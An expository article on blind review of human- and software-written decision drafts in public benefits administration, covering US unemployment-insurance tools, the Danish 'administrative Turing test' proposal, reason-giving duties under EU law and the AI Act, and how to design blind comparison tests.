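# Blind review of human and machine decision drafts in public administration

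## Decision drafts and the officials who check them

In blind review in public administration, an official checks a proposed decision without knowing whether a colleague or a computer program wrote it. This has become a practical matter because language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate prose, can now write passable official documents, and some agencies have begun using them in deciding on benefits. Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a version called the "administrative Turing test" in *What's in the Box?*, a working paper from the University of Copenhagen's law faculty. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) later ran a trial with past unemployment claims in Colorado, described in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*.

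A decision draft is a proposed decision, or part of one, that has no effect until an official has checked it. It may be a whole ruling, a summary of the file, a paragraph of reasons or a list of questions for the applicant. A human draft comes from a person alone, a machine draft from software alone, and an assisted draft from a person using software.

### The path of a claim

Unemployment insurance in the United States shows where such drafts arise. A worker who has lost a job files a claim with the state agency and explains how and why the job ended. The agency notifies the former employer, who supplies details and may dispute the claim, for instance by alleging that the worker quit without reason. An adjudicator, the official who makes the first decision, then determines whether the claimant earned enough in the relevant period and lost the job through no fault of their own. If the employer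 does not contest a layoff, the adjudicator may have almost nothing to investigate.

Other claims are harder. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a claimant who quit and mentions, in passing, worries about staffing and safety at work. Those worries may meet the legal conditions for benefits, but the adjudicator has to ask what was unsafe to find out. This stage, called fact-finding, can take weeks of questions and answers between the agency and the two parties. The US Department of Labor's handbook for quality reviews, revised in 2012, makes the state agency responsible for obtaining and recording the relevant facts, so the agency cannot leave this work to the parties.

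The questions are the first text that software may draft. Many Colorado adjudicators had built their own banks of questions, for example in spreadsheets, and copied and edited suitable ones for each case. The prototype that Magesh and colleagues built with the agency drafts questions in two steps. One model uses the claim papers to list topics for follow-up, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks among the topics and can add instructions, and a second model turns them into questions. The adjudicator rewrites, deletes or adds questions before finalizing the list.

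According to a press release from the vendor, Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), software in Utah gathers information from claimants in conversation, then produces case summaries and timelines for the adjudicator. By that description, the summary is a decision draft, but the questions the software asks may not be, since they seem to go to the claimant without an official reading them first. Summaries need as much checking as anything else in the file, because an official who works from one sees only the facts it includes.

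After fact-finding, the adjudicator decides the case and writes down the outcome and the grounds for it. Software may draft both. The written decision is subject to the duty to give reasons, which exists in some form in most legal systems. This duty requires an authority to state the legal and factual grounds for its decision, so that the person affected can understand and contest it and a court can review it. In the United States, according to *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), constitutional due process generally entitles a benefits applicant to notice, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer. A fault in the drafted reasons can therefore be a legal fault in the decision.

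Either party may appeal, and the case then goes to a hearing before an administrative law judge or, in Nevada, an appeals referee. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, described a tool that summarizes appeal documents and hearing transcripts and recommends an outcome to the referee. It claimed a cut of up to 75 percent in decision times. By 2026 the department was preparing to have a Google tool write the ruling itself, for the referee to sign, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The two accounts appear to concern the same tool. If so, the 75 percent figure deserves little weight, because the agency was competing for a prize and the newspaper found a year later that disappointing accuracy had delayed the rollout,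 which had still not happened.

### Why approval can become a formality

The usual safeguard at each of these points is an official who approves the draft. The amount of work this involves varies widely. At one end of the range Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe, a person answers yes or no to a finished recommendation. At the other, the person works with the software interactively and uses its output as one aid among several. Agencies tend to stress that the human keeps full authority, but authority to change a draft is of little use to an official who has no time to find out what is wrong with it.

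In Nevada, the work on an appeal takes from 10 minutes to several hours without software. The tool takes about five minutes, and an agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review can add another 10 to 30. This saves no time on the simplest appeals. It saves a lot on the long ones, but only because referees now spend at most half an hour on files that used to take them hours. A referee who reread every document and worked the case out afresh would use up most of the time saved.

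Officials may also come to rely on the tool out of habit. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," said Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator who opposes reliance on the tool. Research supports his worry. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared 41 policy documents from around the world with the evidence on how people work with algorithms. Automating part of a task can make the rest harder, erode the operator's skills, and weaken their sense of responsibility for the result. A referee who no longer writes rulings presumably also gets less practice at noticing what a ruling lacks.

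Some laws give agencies a reason to keep human involvement minimal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green points out that such rules, read literally, exempt any decision with nominal human involvement, such as a quick signature. European data protection authorities and the UK Information Commissioner's Office have warned that decisions may still count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. But frequent agreement could come from an inattentive official or from an attentive one with good software.

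### Two errors in opposite directions

Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny automation bias. Green describes its two forms as errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system although it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. Both can easily occur when officials check decision drafts. In tests on old appeals, Nevada's tool sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents and sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law. The agency's director says his staff have fixed both faults. A referee who trusted such a draft would commit an error of omission by not looking for a document the tool had missed, and an error of commission by signing a ruling under the wrong statute.

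Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or mark down an output because a machine produced it. It has had less attention in policy, perhaps because an official who overrules a computer looks conscientious. Yet in the studies that Green reviews, people discounted accurate recommendations as well as relying on inaccurate ones, and when they departed from an algorithm's advice, they typically did so in the wrong cases. American judges, for instance, often override algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial. But a judge may simply fear the consequences of releasing someone, whoever recommended it, so these overrides don't clearly show aversion.

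Most of this research concerns predictions and scores, such as the estimated risk that a defendant will reoffend. A written draft also gives reasons, which should help a careful reviewer, who can check them against the file. But fluent writing may make a hurried reviewer less likely to notice errors. How far the older findings apply to written drafts has to be tested, and experiments on how reviewers respond when they know or guess whether a person or a machine wrote a draft are directly relevant.

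Even if the two tendencies balance on average, both still cause errors. Suppose software drafts 100 rulings and 10 are wrong, the largest share that Nevada's contract with Google allows. A referee trusts the tool too much and passes eight of the ten bad drafts. She also dislikes its style and rejects eight of the 90 sound ones. She has now rejected ten drafts, the same number that were wrong. A supervisor who looks only at her rejection rate will think her well calibrated, even though eight wrong rulings have gone out to claimants and employers and she has spent time rewriting eight sound drafts.

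### Hiding the author

Automation bias and algorithm aversion both depend on what the reviewer believes about the source of a draft. In open review, the ordinary form of approval, the official knows that software produced the draft. Blind review withholds this information. If the reviewer cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote the draft, they have no basis for trusting or disliking it as machine output and have to go by the draft and the file.

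Blind review conceals only who or what wrote the draft. The reviewer still reads the claim, the employer's reply, the evidence and the law, because nobody can check a decision without them. Unlike anonymous exam marking, the method does not conceal the person being judged. A reviewer who is prejudiced against some group of applicants can therefore still apply that prejudice to human and machine drafts alike.

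Blind review requires a mix of human and machine drafts. A reviewer who knows that software writes every draft is doing open review, even if the cover sheet doesn't name the author. The agency therefore needs staff who still write drafts, or old drafts written by people, and it must present all drafts in the same layout. Even then, the style may reveal whether a person or software wrote a draft.

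Blinding also has a drawback, since the author's identity is sometimes useful. An official who knows that a tool has a record of citing the wrong statute will look up its citations first. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned in connection with the Nevada tool that such systems can present invented information as fact. Under blind review, the official does not know which drafts carry this risk and would have to check the citations in all of them, which is probably good practice but takes longer. Blinding does not prevent haste either. A referee with ten minutes for a long file may approve a draft without checking it properly, whether a colleague or a computer wrote it.

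### Before the signature, or on a sample

An agency can use blind review in live cases, before the official signs the decision. In the Copenhagen proposal, a person and an algorithm each draft a decision for the same case, and a senior official who does not know which draft is which finalizes the decision from the more convincing one. This benefits the applicant, because a mistake that the official catches never takes effect. However, someone has to write a human draft for every case reviewed this way, which is the work the software was meant to save.

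The other use is a periodic test. The agency draws a sample of cases, often closed ones for which human drafts already exist, has software draft them again, and asks reviewers to judge the drafts without knowing who or what wrote them. The test doesn't change any applicant's decision. It shows the agency how good the drafts are overall, which can help it decide whether to buy a tool, keep it or limit it to simpler cases. A good result doesn't guarantee that any single draft is sound, so the official who signs a ruling still has to read it. The result may also become outdated, because the software and the law may both change before the next test.

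Nevada's trials on old appeals resembled a periodic test. The contract required the tool's decisions to be correct 90 percent of the time, as judged by state workers. If those workers knew they were grading the tool, as people testing a new product normally do, the figure reflects both the quality of the rulings and the graders' attitude to the machine, and it could be too high or too low. The requirement also lacks a comparison with how often the same workers would approve a referee's ruling, and without that nobody can say whether 90 percent is good.

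A blind test could build on the quality assurance reviews that agencies already run, in which specialist staff re-examine a sample of past decisions. For unemployment insurance, the US Department of Labor requires every state to draw a random sample each quarter, of at least 100 determinations in states that issue 100,000 or more a year and at least 60 in the others. Half of the sampled determinations concern the end of the job and half other conditions of eligibility. Trained reviewers score the facts that the adjudicator obtained from the claimant, the employer and others, the application of law and policy, and the written determination. A determination passes with 95 or 100 points, and the federal standard is that 75 percent of those reviewed should pass.

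The sampling procedure, trained staff and scoring rules are therefore in place. To run a periodic blind test, an agency would have to add a machine draft to set beside the human one and a way to conceal which is which. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues used the agency's own quality assurance team to judge fact-finding questions from the model alone, from adjudicators working with it and from adjudicators working unaided.

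## The administrative Turing test and the legal objections to it

In Denmark, a parent who gives up paid work to care for a seriously ill child can claim compensation for the lost earnings. Section 42 of the Danish Act on Social Services covers children with a substantial and permanent impairment or a "serious, chronic or long-term illness", if the child needs care at home and a parent is the best person to give it. Olsen and colleagues build their proposal around an applicant they call Parent A. The municipality has rejected Parent A's claim because it does not consider the illness serious, and Parent A wants an explanation. Software whose workings nobody can fully interpret may have written the first draft of the rejection.

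In a 2019 working paper, Olsen, Slosser, Hildebrandt and Wiesener, three legal scholars and a professor of software engineering, argued that the software does not change what the municipality owes Parent A. They proposed the administrative Turing test as a way to make sure that this holds in practice. A revised version of the paper appeared as a book chapter in 2021, without Wiesener as a co-author.

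### Legal reasons and causal accounts

An explanation of the rejection could be causal or legal. A causal explanation traces what produced the decision, such as activity in a caseworker's brain or the numerical weights in a language model's neural network. A legal explanation connects the decision to the law. Olsen and colleagues divide it into the legislation on which the decision rests, the salient facts, and the main links between them, including any points where the authority used its discretion. From a legal explanation, Parent A would learn which provision applies, which facts about the child's illness mattered, and why the illness does not legally count as serious.

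The law has never required a municipality to describe its caseworkers' neurons or upbringing. Even an accurate description would not help Parent A contest the decision, because it would not show how the facts and the law lead to a rejection. Olsen and colleagues think the same is true of a description of an algorithm's weights. They conclude that an authority using opaque software must give the citizen the same reasons it would have to give for a purely human decision, and no more. They compare the official to a translator who reworks a draft from Google Translate. The finished translation is what matters, and it is no worse because Google keeps its algorithm secret.

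This standard has specific requirements. Section 24 of the Danish Act on Public Administration requires an authority to state the provisions it applied, the main considerations behind any use of discretion, and the facts that considerably influenced the decision. In one case that Olsen and colleagues cite, a municipality refused to continue compensating a man who was too ill to work, citing a new health declaration from his doctor. The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman found the explanation insufficient because the municipality had not stated how the new declaration differed from the old one or how the difference led to the refusal. An official can check a machine draft for this fault without knowing anything about the software.

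However, the survey in the 2019 paper shows that European law treats people and software less uniformly than the premise suggests. Germany does not require authorities to give reasons for some decisions issued in large numbers or by automatic means, and it bars fully automated decisions where the authority has discretion. France requires authorities to disclose algorithmic processing. Lawmakers have sometimes required less of software than of people, and sometimes more. The single human standard is a recommendation about what the law should be, so it has to be defended against alternatives.

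*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues for one alternative, rights to test algorithmic decisions. A caseworker who misunderstands "long-term" harms her own applicants, while software with the same fault can repeat it across thousands of cases. A lawyer can cross-examine the caseworker but not the software. However, someone can add a hospital letter to Parent A's file, run the software again and see whether the outcome changes, which is rarely possible with a person. The comparison is exact for a numerical score, the paper's example, but a language model's answers can vary from run to run, so the tester would have to repeat the test many times. Still, a right limited to written reasons would give Parent A no access to this evidence.

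Administrative law also sets standards for the whole decision-making process, not only the reasons given. According to *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), a decision-maker must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Olsen and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a program that learns from past cases may pick up on the applicant's gender or income, or even on a characteristic way of using punctuation in the case notes. If the software recommended rejecting Parent A because of the punctuation, then drafted flawless reasons about the illness, nothing in the text would reveal the problem. The decision would be safe only if the official worked out from the file that the rejection was right, in which case the punctuation would no longer matter. The argument for judging a draft by its reasons therefore relies heavily on the official who reads it.

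### Splitting the caseload and drafting twice

Olsen and colleagues suggest two ways of organizing this work, which an agency could use separately or together. In the first, the agency splits the caseload at random, for example 80 percent to the algorithm and 20 percent to a caseworker, and each case gets a single draft. An official finalizes and signs every decision. The agency then pools all the final decisions and uses them to update the algorithm.

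The other is double drafting, which is the administrative Turing test itself. For a share of the caseload, 10 percent in the 2019 example, a caseworker and the algorithm each draft a decision on the same case, in a standardized format that makes it harder to recognize the author by style. An official receives both drafts without knowing which is which, chooses the one that is more convincing for deciding the case and gives the citizen a satisfactory explanation, and finalizes the decision from it. The final decision is added to the algorithm's training data. The 2021 version drops the percentages and has a senior civil servant make the choice instead of another caseworker.

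Both arrangements are meant to solve a problem with software that learns from an agency's past decisions. Once such software drafts most new decisions, the agency can either add them to the training data or leave them out. If it adds them, and officials change little, the algorithm increasingly learns from its own output, creating a feedback loop. If it leaves them out, the algorithm keeps applying the practice of the year its training stopped. It would keep rejecting applications based on a condition that doctors have since learned to diagnose and that caseworkers would now recognize as serious. Human drafts add new interpretations to the data, because caseworkers respond to changes in medicine, policy and society that don't appear in old files.

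The 80/20 split protects better against frozen practice than double drafting does. Out of 1,000 decisions under the split, 200 begin as human drafts, and all of them reach the training data in some form. Under double drafting, caseworkers write drafts for 100 of the 1,000 cases, but only the drafts the official chooses count. If the official chooses the human draft half the time and software alone drafts the other 900 cases (the proposal leaves this open), 50 decisions begin as human drafts.

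Choosing between two drafts may also work against new interpretations. Suppose a caseworker is the first to accept a newly recognized condition as serious, while the algorithm rejects the claim in the language of 200 earlier rejections. A senior official who signed many of those rejections may find the familiar draft more convincing, and the new interpretation would never enter the data. If the caseload is split between caseworkers and the algorithm, the caseworker's draft at least doesn't have to compete with another. An agency worried mainly about practice becoming fixed should split the caseload, and one that wants to compare quality should have both draft each decision.

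The design reflects the technology of 2019. An agency that gives written instructions to a general language model does not retrain it after each decision. But if the tool searches past decisions for examples to follow, it can retrieve its own earlier drafts, so the feedback loop may persist without retraining.

### Telling drafts apart and choosing the better one

In Alan Turing's test of 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Olsen and colleagues adopt a similar criterion in their introduction, saying that an agency may use algorithmic decisions only if a caseworker cannot immediately tell them from human ones. In the procedure they describe, however, the official only chooses the more convincing draft and is not asked to guess who or what wrote it.

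These criteria can give opposite results. Suppose Parent A's child has a rare metabolic disorder. The caseworker's draft is four sentences long and rejects the claim because the illness "does not qualify as serious". The machine draft goes through the hospital records in order, cites the consultant's expectation that treatment will last for years, and grants compensation. The official recognizes the machine draft at once, since no colleague writes at such length, so the software fails the criterion in the introduction. The official still prefers that draft because it deals with the evidence, so the software wins under the procedure.

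Now suppose the software has learned to imitate the office's rejections and produces much the same four sentences. The official cannot tell the two drafts apart, so the software passes, even though its draft is also inadequate and Parent A would be better off with the software that failed.

An agency can also make drafts harder to tell apart without improving them. A strict template, for example, hides the author's style but does not change the reasoning. Testing whether officials can identify the machine draft shows whether the review was really blind, but it is a poor measure of the software. Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, puts less weight on imitation. He aims to ensure that a system combining people and software meets the legal requirements for explanation. The distinctive feature of his approach is what he calls "author blindness", which means that the official does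 not know who or what wrote each draft.

Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, explainability, and score-based natural language processing in benefits administration*, describe a similar test for courts, the "Modified John Henry Test" of the American law professor Eugene Volokh. Under this test, a program may write judicial opinions if nobody can distinguish them from those of sufficiently expert human judges. The expert standard matters because software that matches an overworked caseworker hasn't necessarily matched a good one. Pasquale and Malgieri ask how long a pass should remain valid, given that judicial work changes. Double drafting addresses this by continuing the comparison indefinitely, which requires people to keep writing drafts.

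Neither version of the proposal states how often officials may prefer the human draft before the agency must stop using the software. If they preferred it in nine cases out of ten, the procedure would continue. Most of the double-drafted decisions would then be based on a human draft, but the algorithm would still draft decisions in cases without one. To work as a test, the procedure needs a threshold for withdrawing the software and enough comparisons to show reliably whether that threshold has been reached.

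### Convincing drafts and correct ones

Choosing the more convincing draft is better than checking for imitation, but a convincing draft can be wrong. For example, the hospital's letter on Parent A's child might read "may improve with treatment". The machine draft changes this to "is expected to recover" and bases a clear, well-organized rejection on it, while the caseworker's draft reports the letter correctly in clumsy prose. An official will probably choose the rejection unless they compare both drafts with the letter.

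Under the proposal, the official looks for a draft that is convincing for deciding the case and satisfactory as an explanation to the citizen, without separately judging whether the facts and the law are right. A conscientious official would presumably find a draft that misquotes a letter unconvincing. But an official who now has two drafts to read may have less time for the file and judge by the prose. A fluent caseworker can also mislead, and a blind choice would favor fluent drafts whether a person or a machine wrote them.

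The one real protection double drafting offers here is that a disagreement between the drafts, on the outcome or on a fact, shows the official that at least one is mistaken and where to look in the file. With a single machine draft, the official has no such warning. The protection disappears when both drafts contain the same mistake, and the official may then choose between them on style alone.

Adding final decisions to the training data can reinforce officials' mistakes, because the algorithm learns from whatever they sign. If officials tend to prefer polish to accuracy, polished but inaccurate decisions will accumulate in the data, and later drafts will imitate them. An agency could prevent much of this by having the official check facts, law and clarity separately before choosing a draft, and by keeping each decision out of the training data until someone has verified it.

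### The true grounds of a decision

A draft can be right about the facts and the law and still give an untruthful explanation of the decision. In their 2019 account of Danish law, Olsen and colleagues write that an explanation must be truthful and set out the grounds that "led to" the decision. In the 2021 version, they write of the grounds that "support" it. The difference matters for generated text because plausible reasons written after a decision can support it without having led to it.

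European Union law is closer to the earlier wording. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a record of a decision must preserve, the Court of Justice requires reasons to "disclose in a clear and unequivocal fashion the reasoning followed by the institution". Only the reasons the authority relied on at the time count. The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, whom the paper discusses, warns that public bodies may instead offer justifications they constructed afterwards.

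The practical difficulty has changed since the proposal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) expressed doubt that an algorithmic system could easily produce what Australian law calls a statement of reasons, which sets out the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. A language model can now write such a document in seconds, but it remains doubtful whether the document reports how anybody reached the decision.

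Pasquale and Malgieri think it generally cannot. In the arrangement they criticize, software scores a benefits claim by its resemblance to past claims, and a chatbot then writes an explanation of the result. The explanation may be consistent and comprehensible, but it played no part in the decision, which rested on the score. They add that a language model predicts the next word and does not reason about law and facts. That description of the models is dated, but the main objection does not depend on it. A far more capable model would still be inventing reasons if it explained a score that another program had produced on different grounds.

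The Copenhagen test differs in that the official sees the reasons before the decision is made. If the official reads Parent A's file, considers the reasons in the machine draft and adopts them because they are right, they become the grounds on which the authority acts, and a letter stating them is truthful. It doesn't matter that software proposed them first, just as it would not matter if a junior colleague had. If the official instead skims two drafts that both recommend rejection and signs the neater one, a letter with the same text is untruthful, because it describes reasoning that nobody at the municipality has carried out.

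Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023) that giving someone adequate reasons is part of respecting their agency, and that predictions nobody can understand compromise this. They reject the comparison between opaque models and the human brain. Law is concerned with motivating reasons, meaning considerations that count in favor of a decision and that the decision-maker actually had in mind. People are not black boxes in this respect, because one can ask them for their reasons and examine the answers.

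In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) agree that the law requires justifying reasons but deny that these have to come from anyone's motives. A caseworker's motives may be arbitrary and unrelated to what justifies the decision. When Parent A asks for an explanation, the caseworker has to give the municipality's reasons, not her own, because the decision is the municipality's. People also tend to fit explanations to their behavior afterwards, which is partly why the law requires reviewable reasons. Slosser and Olsen hold that if software can produce reasons that justify the decision as well as a person's would, nothing else about those reasons matters.

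Slosser and Olsen are right that the reasons belong to the institution, but an institution can give reasons it did not act on. The Court of Justice's formula refers to the reasoning the institution "followed", and a municipality reasons only through its officials and procedures. If no official considered the grounds in Parent A's letter, calling them the municipality's own does not make them true. Slosser and Olsen do write that institutions must be robust enough to guard against persuasive but false explanations from any source. Guarding against them requires evidence that an official did the thinking. Cobbe suggests that the law may need a way for decision-makers to show that they did not simply adopt an automated output. A blind choice between two drafts could help if the official recorded which passages of the file settled the choice.

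Writing a decision is part of thinking it through. Pasquale and Malgieri point out that a judge with a vague grasp of a statute may change their mind when they have to write the opinion, and automated drafting removes that opportunity. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public law site, goes further and asks whether thinking is a duty that officials may not delegate. Under the Copenhagen proposal, caseworkers still draft some of the decisions. If Parent A's is not one of them, nobody writes it from scratch, although the signing official can still rethink it.

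### Slosser's own caveats

Slosser himself acknowledged in 2022 that the method suits only a small set of decisions, in which agencies work from written files, handle many similar cases and rely on earlier practice. His examples include land use, consumer complaints, public procurement complaints and some benefits. He also noted that harder cases may need a fuller explanation than the model provides. The reliance on written files seems to exclude decisions that depend on an interview or an inspection, since an algorithm drafting from the file would lack evidence that the caseworker had.

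Another caveat is that the argument assumes the explanations authorities give today are meaningful enough. Slosser concedes that building on them could entrench agencies' reluctance to go into detail. He describes a typical rejection as boilerplate text with the rules, followed by a statement that the applicant's information did not meet the criteria. The phrase "human standard" can therefore mean either what the law requires of people or what people actually write. The ombudsman applied the first meaning in the case of the man with the health declaration. A comparison with ordinary caseworkers' drafts applies the second, and software can win it by being slightly less vague than a typical letter. An agency can reduce this problem by also measuring both drafts against the legal requirements, so that both can fail.

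Slosser's remaining caveat is that applicants may trust a boilerplate explanation from a human but not the same words from a machine. He calls this a behavioral obstacle, not a legal issue as such. An agency might be tempted to avoid the obstacle by not disclosing its use of a machine, which would raise a legal issue.

### What the official and the citizen may know

The 2019 paper combines secrecy towards the official who reviews a draft with secrecy towards the citizen who receives the decision. If drafting is anonymous and a person signs every decision, Olsen and colleagues write, recipients "will not know" how the authority produced theirs, though they can still challenge its legal justification. The 2021 version softens this to "may not know". Hiding a draft's author from the official makes the judgment fairer, but once the official has signed, hiding it from Parent A contributes nothing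 to that judgment. A computer system can record the author of each draft, conceal it during the review and add it to the letter afterwards.

French law shows why the distinction is needed. As of 2019, an individual decision based on algorithmic processing had to include an explicit notice of that fact, and the citizen could then ask for the rules of the processing and the main features of its use. Failure to disclose would make a decision invalid only from July 2020 and only if it was fully automated, and Olsen and colleagues report that few authorities complied. Still, a French agency that never told Parent A about the machine draft would probably be breaking the notice rule. It is arguable whether a decision is based on algorithmic processing when the official has read both drafts and chosen the human one. Giving notice in every double-drafted case is safest, because the machine draft may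 have influenced the official even if the official chose the other one.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions, is less of a problem for double drafting. An official who weighs two drafts and finalizes one exercises judgment, which Olsen and colleagues see as an advantage of their design. A split caseload is more open to challenge under Article 22, because an official could quickly sign a long run of single machine drafts. If the official's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, Parent A may also lose the regulation's specific right to information about automated decisions and the "logic involved". More human involvement could then leave the citizen knowing less about the software, which is a reason not to rely on data protection law alone.

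The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even when a decision is not fully automated. It classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Software that drafts Parent A's whole decision, including the outcome, seems to fall within this category. Pasquale and Malgieri doubted that the category would cover a generative tool that only writes explanations for decisions made elsewhere.

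Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. Some systems already in service may have longer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) includes a separate transitional rule that gives systems intended for public authorities until August 2030.

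It is unclear whether an official can oversee a system without knowing which draft it wrote. Blinding serves the article's aim of countering automation bias, and the official remains free to reject either draft. But oversight under the article also seems to depend on being able to recognize the system's output, if only to look for its typical faults.

An agency could meet both concerns by dividing the task into two steps. The official first chooses a draft blind and records the choice. The computer then reveals whether a person or the machine wrote each draft, and the official checks the chosen draft for known faults before signing. The record preserves the unbiased comparison, and the official knows the draft's source when taking responsibility for the decision. In the split caseload, too, the official could assess each draft blind before learning its source. Because Article 14 does not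 apply yet, courts have had no occasion to rule on whether blinding throughout would be acceptable.

Under Article 26 of the Act, an agency must also tell people when it uses such a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If a resulting decision significantly and adversely affects someone, Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on explanation duties in EU law, had found that neither the draft Act nor data protection law resolved what the duty to give reasons leaves unclear when AI informs a decision. Article 26 is in the postponed chapter, but the timing of Article 86 is less clear because it lies outside that chapter.

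Article 86 goes beyond the standard that Olsen and colleagues defend, because an authority has no comparable duty to explain the role of a junior caseworker who wrote a draft. Double drafting can still satisfy Article 86. The agency knows who or what wrote each draft, even if the official did not. It could tell Parent A that a caseworker and a program each drafted a decision, and that an official chose the program's draft without knowing its source. It could also explain what the official changed.

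### LEGALESE, LEXplain and the missing trial

Olsen later worked with the Danish Appeals Board, which hears complaints about municipal welfare decisions, on a project called LEGALESE. The project did not run the administrative Turing test. *Applying NLP to Support Legal Decision-making in Administrative Appeal Boards* (2023), by Olsen, Højmark-Bertelsen and Schwemer, describes a tool, Case Match, that finds past decisions similar to a new case. The project focused on section 41 of the social services law, which concerns the extra costs of raising a child with a disability or long-term illness. The board decides around 800 complaints a year under section 41, and the same caseworkers decide more than 1,000 a year under section 42, which applies to Parent A.

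Case Match compares the citizen's complaint and the municipality's two decisions with the documents of closed cases, then shows the caseworker the most similar files. It neither suggests an outcome nor writes a draft, because its designers feared automation bias. The caseworker has to decide whether an old case is comparable and can copy its reasoning or write something new. LEGALESE thus guards against automation bias by not showing caseworkers machine drafts, whereas the administrative Turing test presents the drafts and hides their source. The planned evaluation was a questionnaire asking caseworkers whether the tool found similar cases. This could measure whether they liked the tool, but not whether their decisions improved.

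A further project, LEXplain, runs from 2025 to 2028 with funding from the Research Council of Norway. Olsen leads it with Hildebrandt and Ragna Aarli of the University of Bergen, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Explainability requirements for AI used in legal decision-making (LEXplain)*. According to the project description, the researchers plan to study how tax and welfare authorities in Denmark and Norway give reasons, interview their caseworkers, and build a prototype that combines language models with structured legal knowledge and databases of past cases. The description does not mention blind comparisons of drafts. Speakers at the LEXplain opening conference also discussed new Norwegian rules on explaining the use of AI in public administration, so the project will have to deal with what citizens know about that use as well as what officials know.

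No public agency appears to have run the full administrative Turing test, in which a live case gets two drafts, a blinded official signs the decision, and the result is added to the training data. The legal arguments for and against the test therefore remain untested in practice. The Colorado trial covered only fact-finding questions for past claims, so it did not test them either.

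## How a blind review is designed and what its numbers show about quality

An agency that runs a periodic test on closed cases can set in advance the threshold and the number of comparisons, both of which the Copenhagen proposal leaves open. Suppose a state unemployment agency wants to test a tool that drafts decisions, and can use ten experienced reviewers and 200 closed claims.

### From the case file to the sealed verdict

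The agency first draws the cases. A simple random sample might consist mostly of undisputed layoffs, for which almost any draft would be adequate. To avoid this, the agency can use stratified random sampling, which divides the caseload into groups, such as disputed and undisputed claims, and draws at random within each. If disputed claims are 10 percent of the caseload but half the sample, the agency has to weight the results to match the caseload. If the machine wins 60 percent of comparisons on undisputed claims and 40 percent on disputed ones, the plain average is 50 percent, but the weighted figure is 58 percent. The lower result on disputed claims may still be a reason not to use the tool for them. Magesh and colleagues also stratified their Colorado sample by claimants' demographic characteristics, which a test for bias would need.

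A caseworker and the software each draft a decision from the same file, as it stood when the original decision was due. A later appeal ruling left in the file would reveal the answer. For the same reason, the caseworker should not have handled the claim before, and the software should not have been trained on it. The agency could save labor by using the old decision as the human draft, but it would then be comparing the software with work done under the pressure of a backlog. A fresh draft has the opposite problem, because a caseworker who knows about the test may take unusual care. The agency should use the software's first draft, since choosing the best of five would test a procedure it does not intend to use.

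Someone who will not judge the drafts puts them into one layout and removes names, file data and other traces of authorship. Setting the format before drafting, as Olsen and colleagues suggested, is better than editing afterwards, because editing can change the quality, for example by improving a caseworker's spelling. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study that compared AI models with professionals in 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) deleted the models' names from file names but left style and content unchanged. Some of the work probably remained recognizable, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

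Another way to hide a draft's author is to limit the machine's output to what a person would produce. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical version of draft and approval. Either software or a sonographer (an ultrasound technician) first estimated how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and a cardiologist then checked the estimate and could change it. The software could trace every heartbeat in a recording, but the researchers showed the cardiologists only one tracing to help conceal its source. This protected the blinding but may have put the software at a disadvantage. An agency faces the same tradeoff if it trims machine drafts to the length of a caseworker's, and its results will hold only for trimmed drafts.

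A computer randomly labels the two drafts in each pair A and B. Reviewers who favor whichever draft they read first will then favor the human and machine drafts about equally often.

At least two reviewers judge each pair without seeing each other's verdicts, because one verdict is weak evidence. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each pair of machine-generated research reports with the source hidden, and any two of them agreed only 58 percent of the time. The graders in Patwardhan and colleagues' study agreed 71 percent of the time and took more than an hour per comparison on average. At that pace, having two reviewers judge each of 200 pairs would take more than 400 hours, or over ten weeks of one person's work. Comparing drafts of unemployment claim decisions should be faster, since the tasks in that study took a professional about seven hours to do, but it would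 still take up significant staff time at an agency with a backlog.

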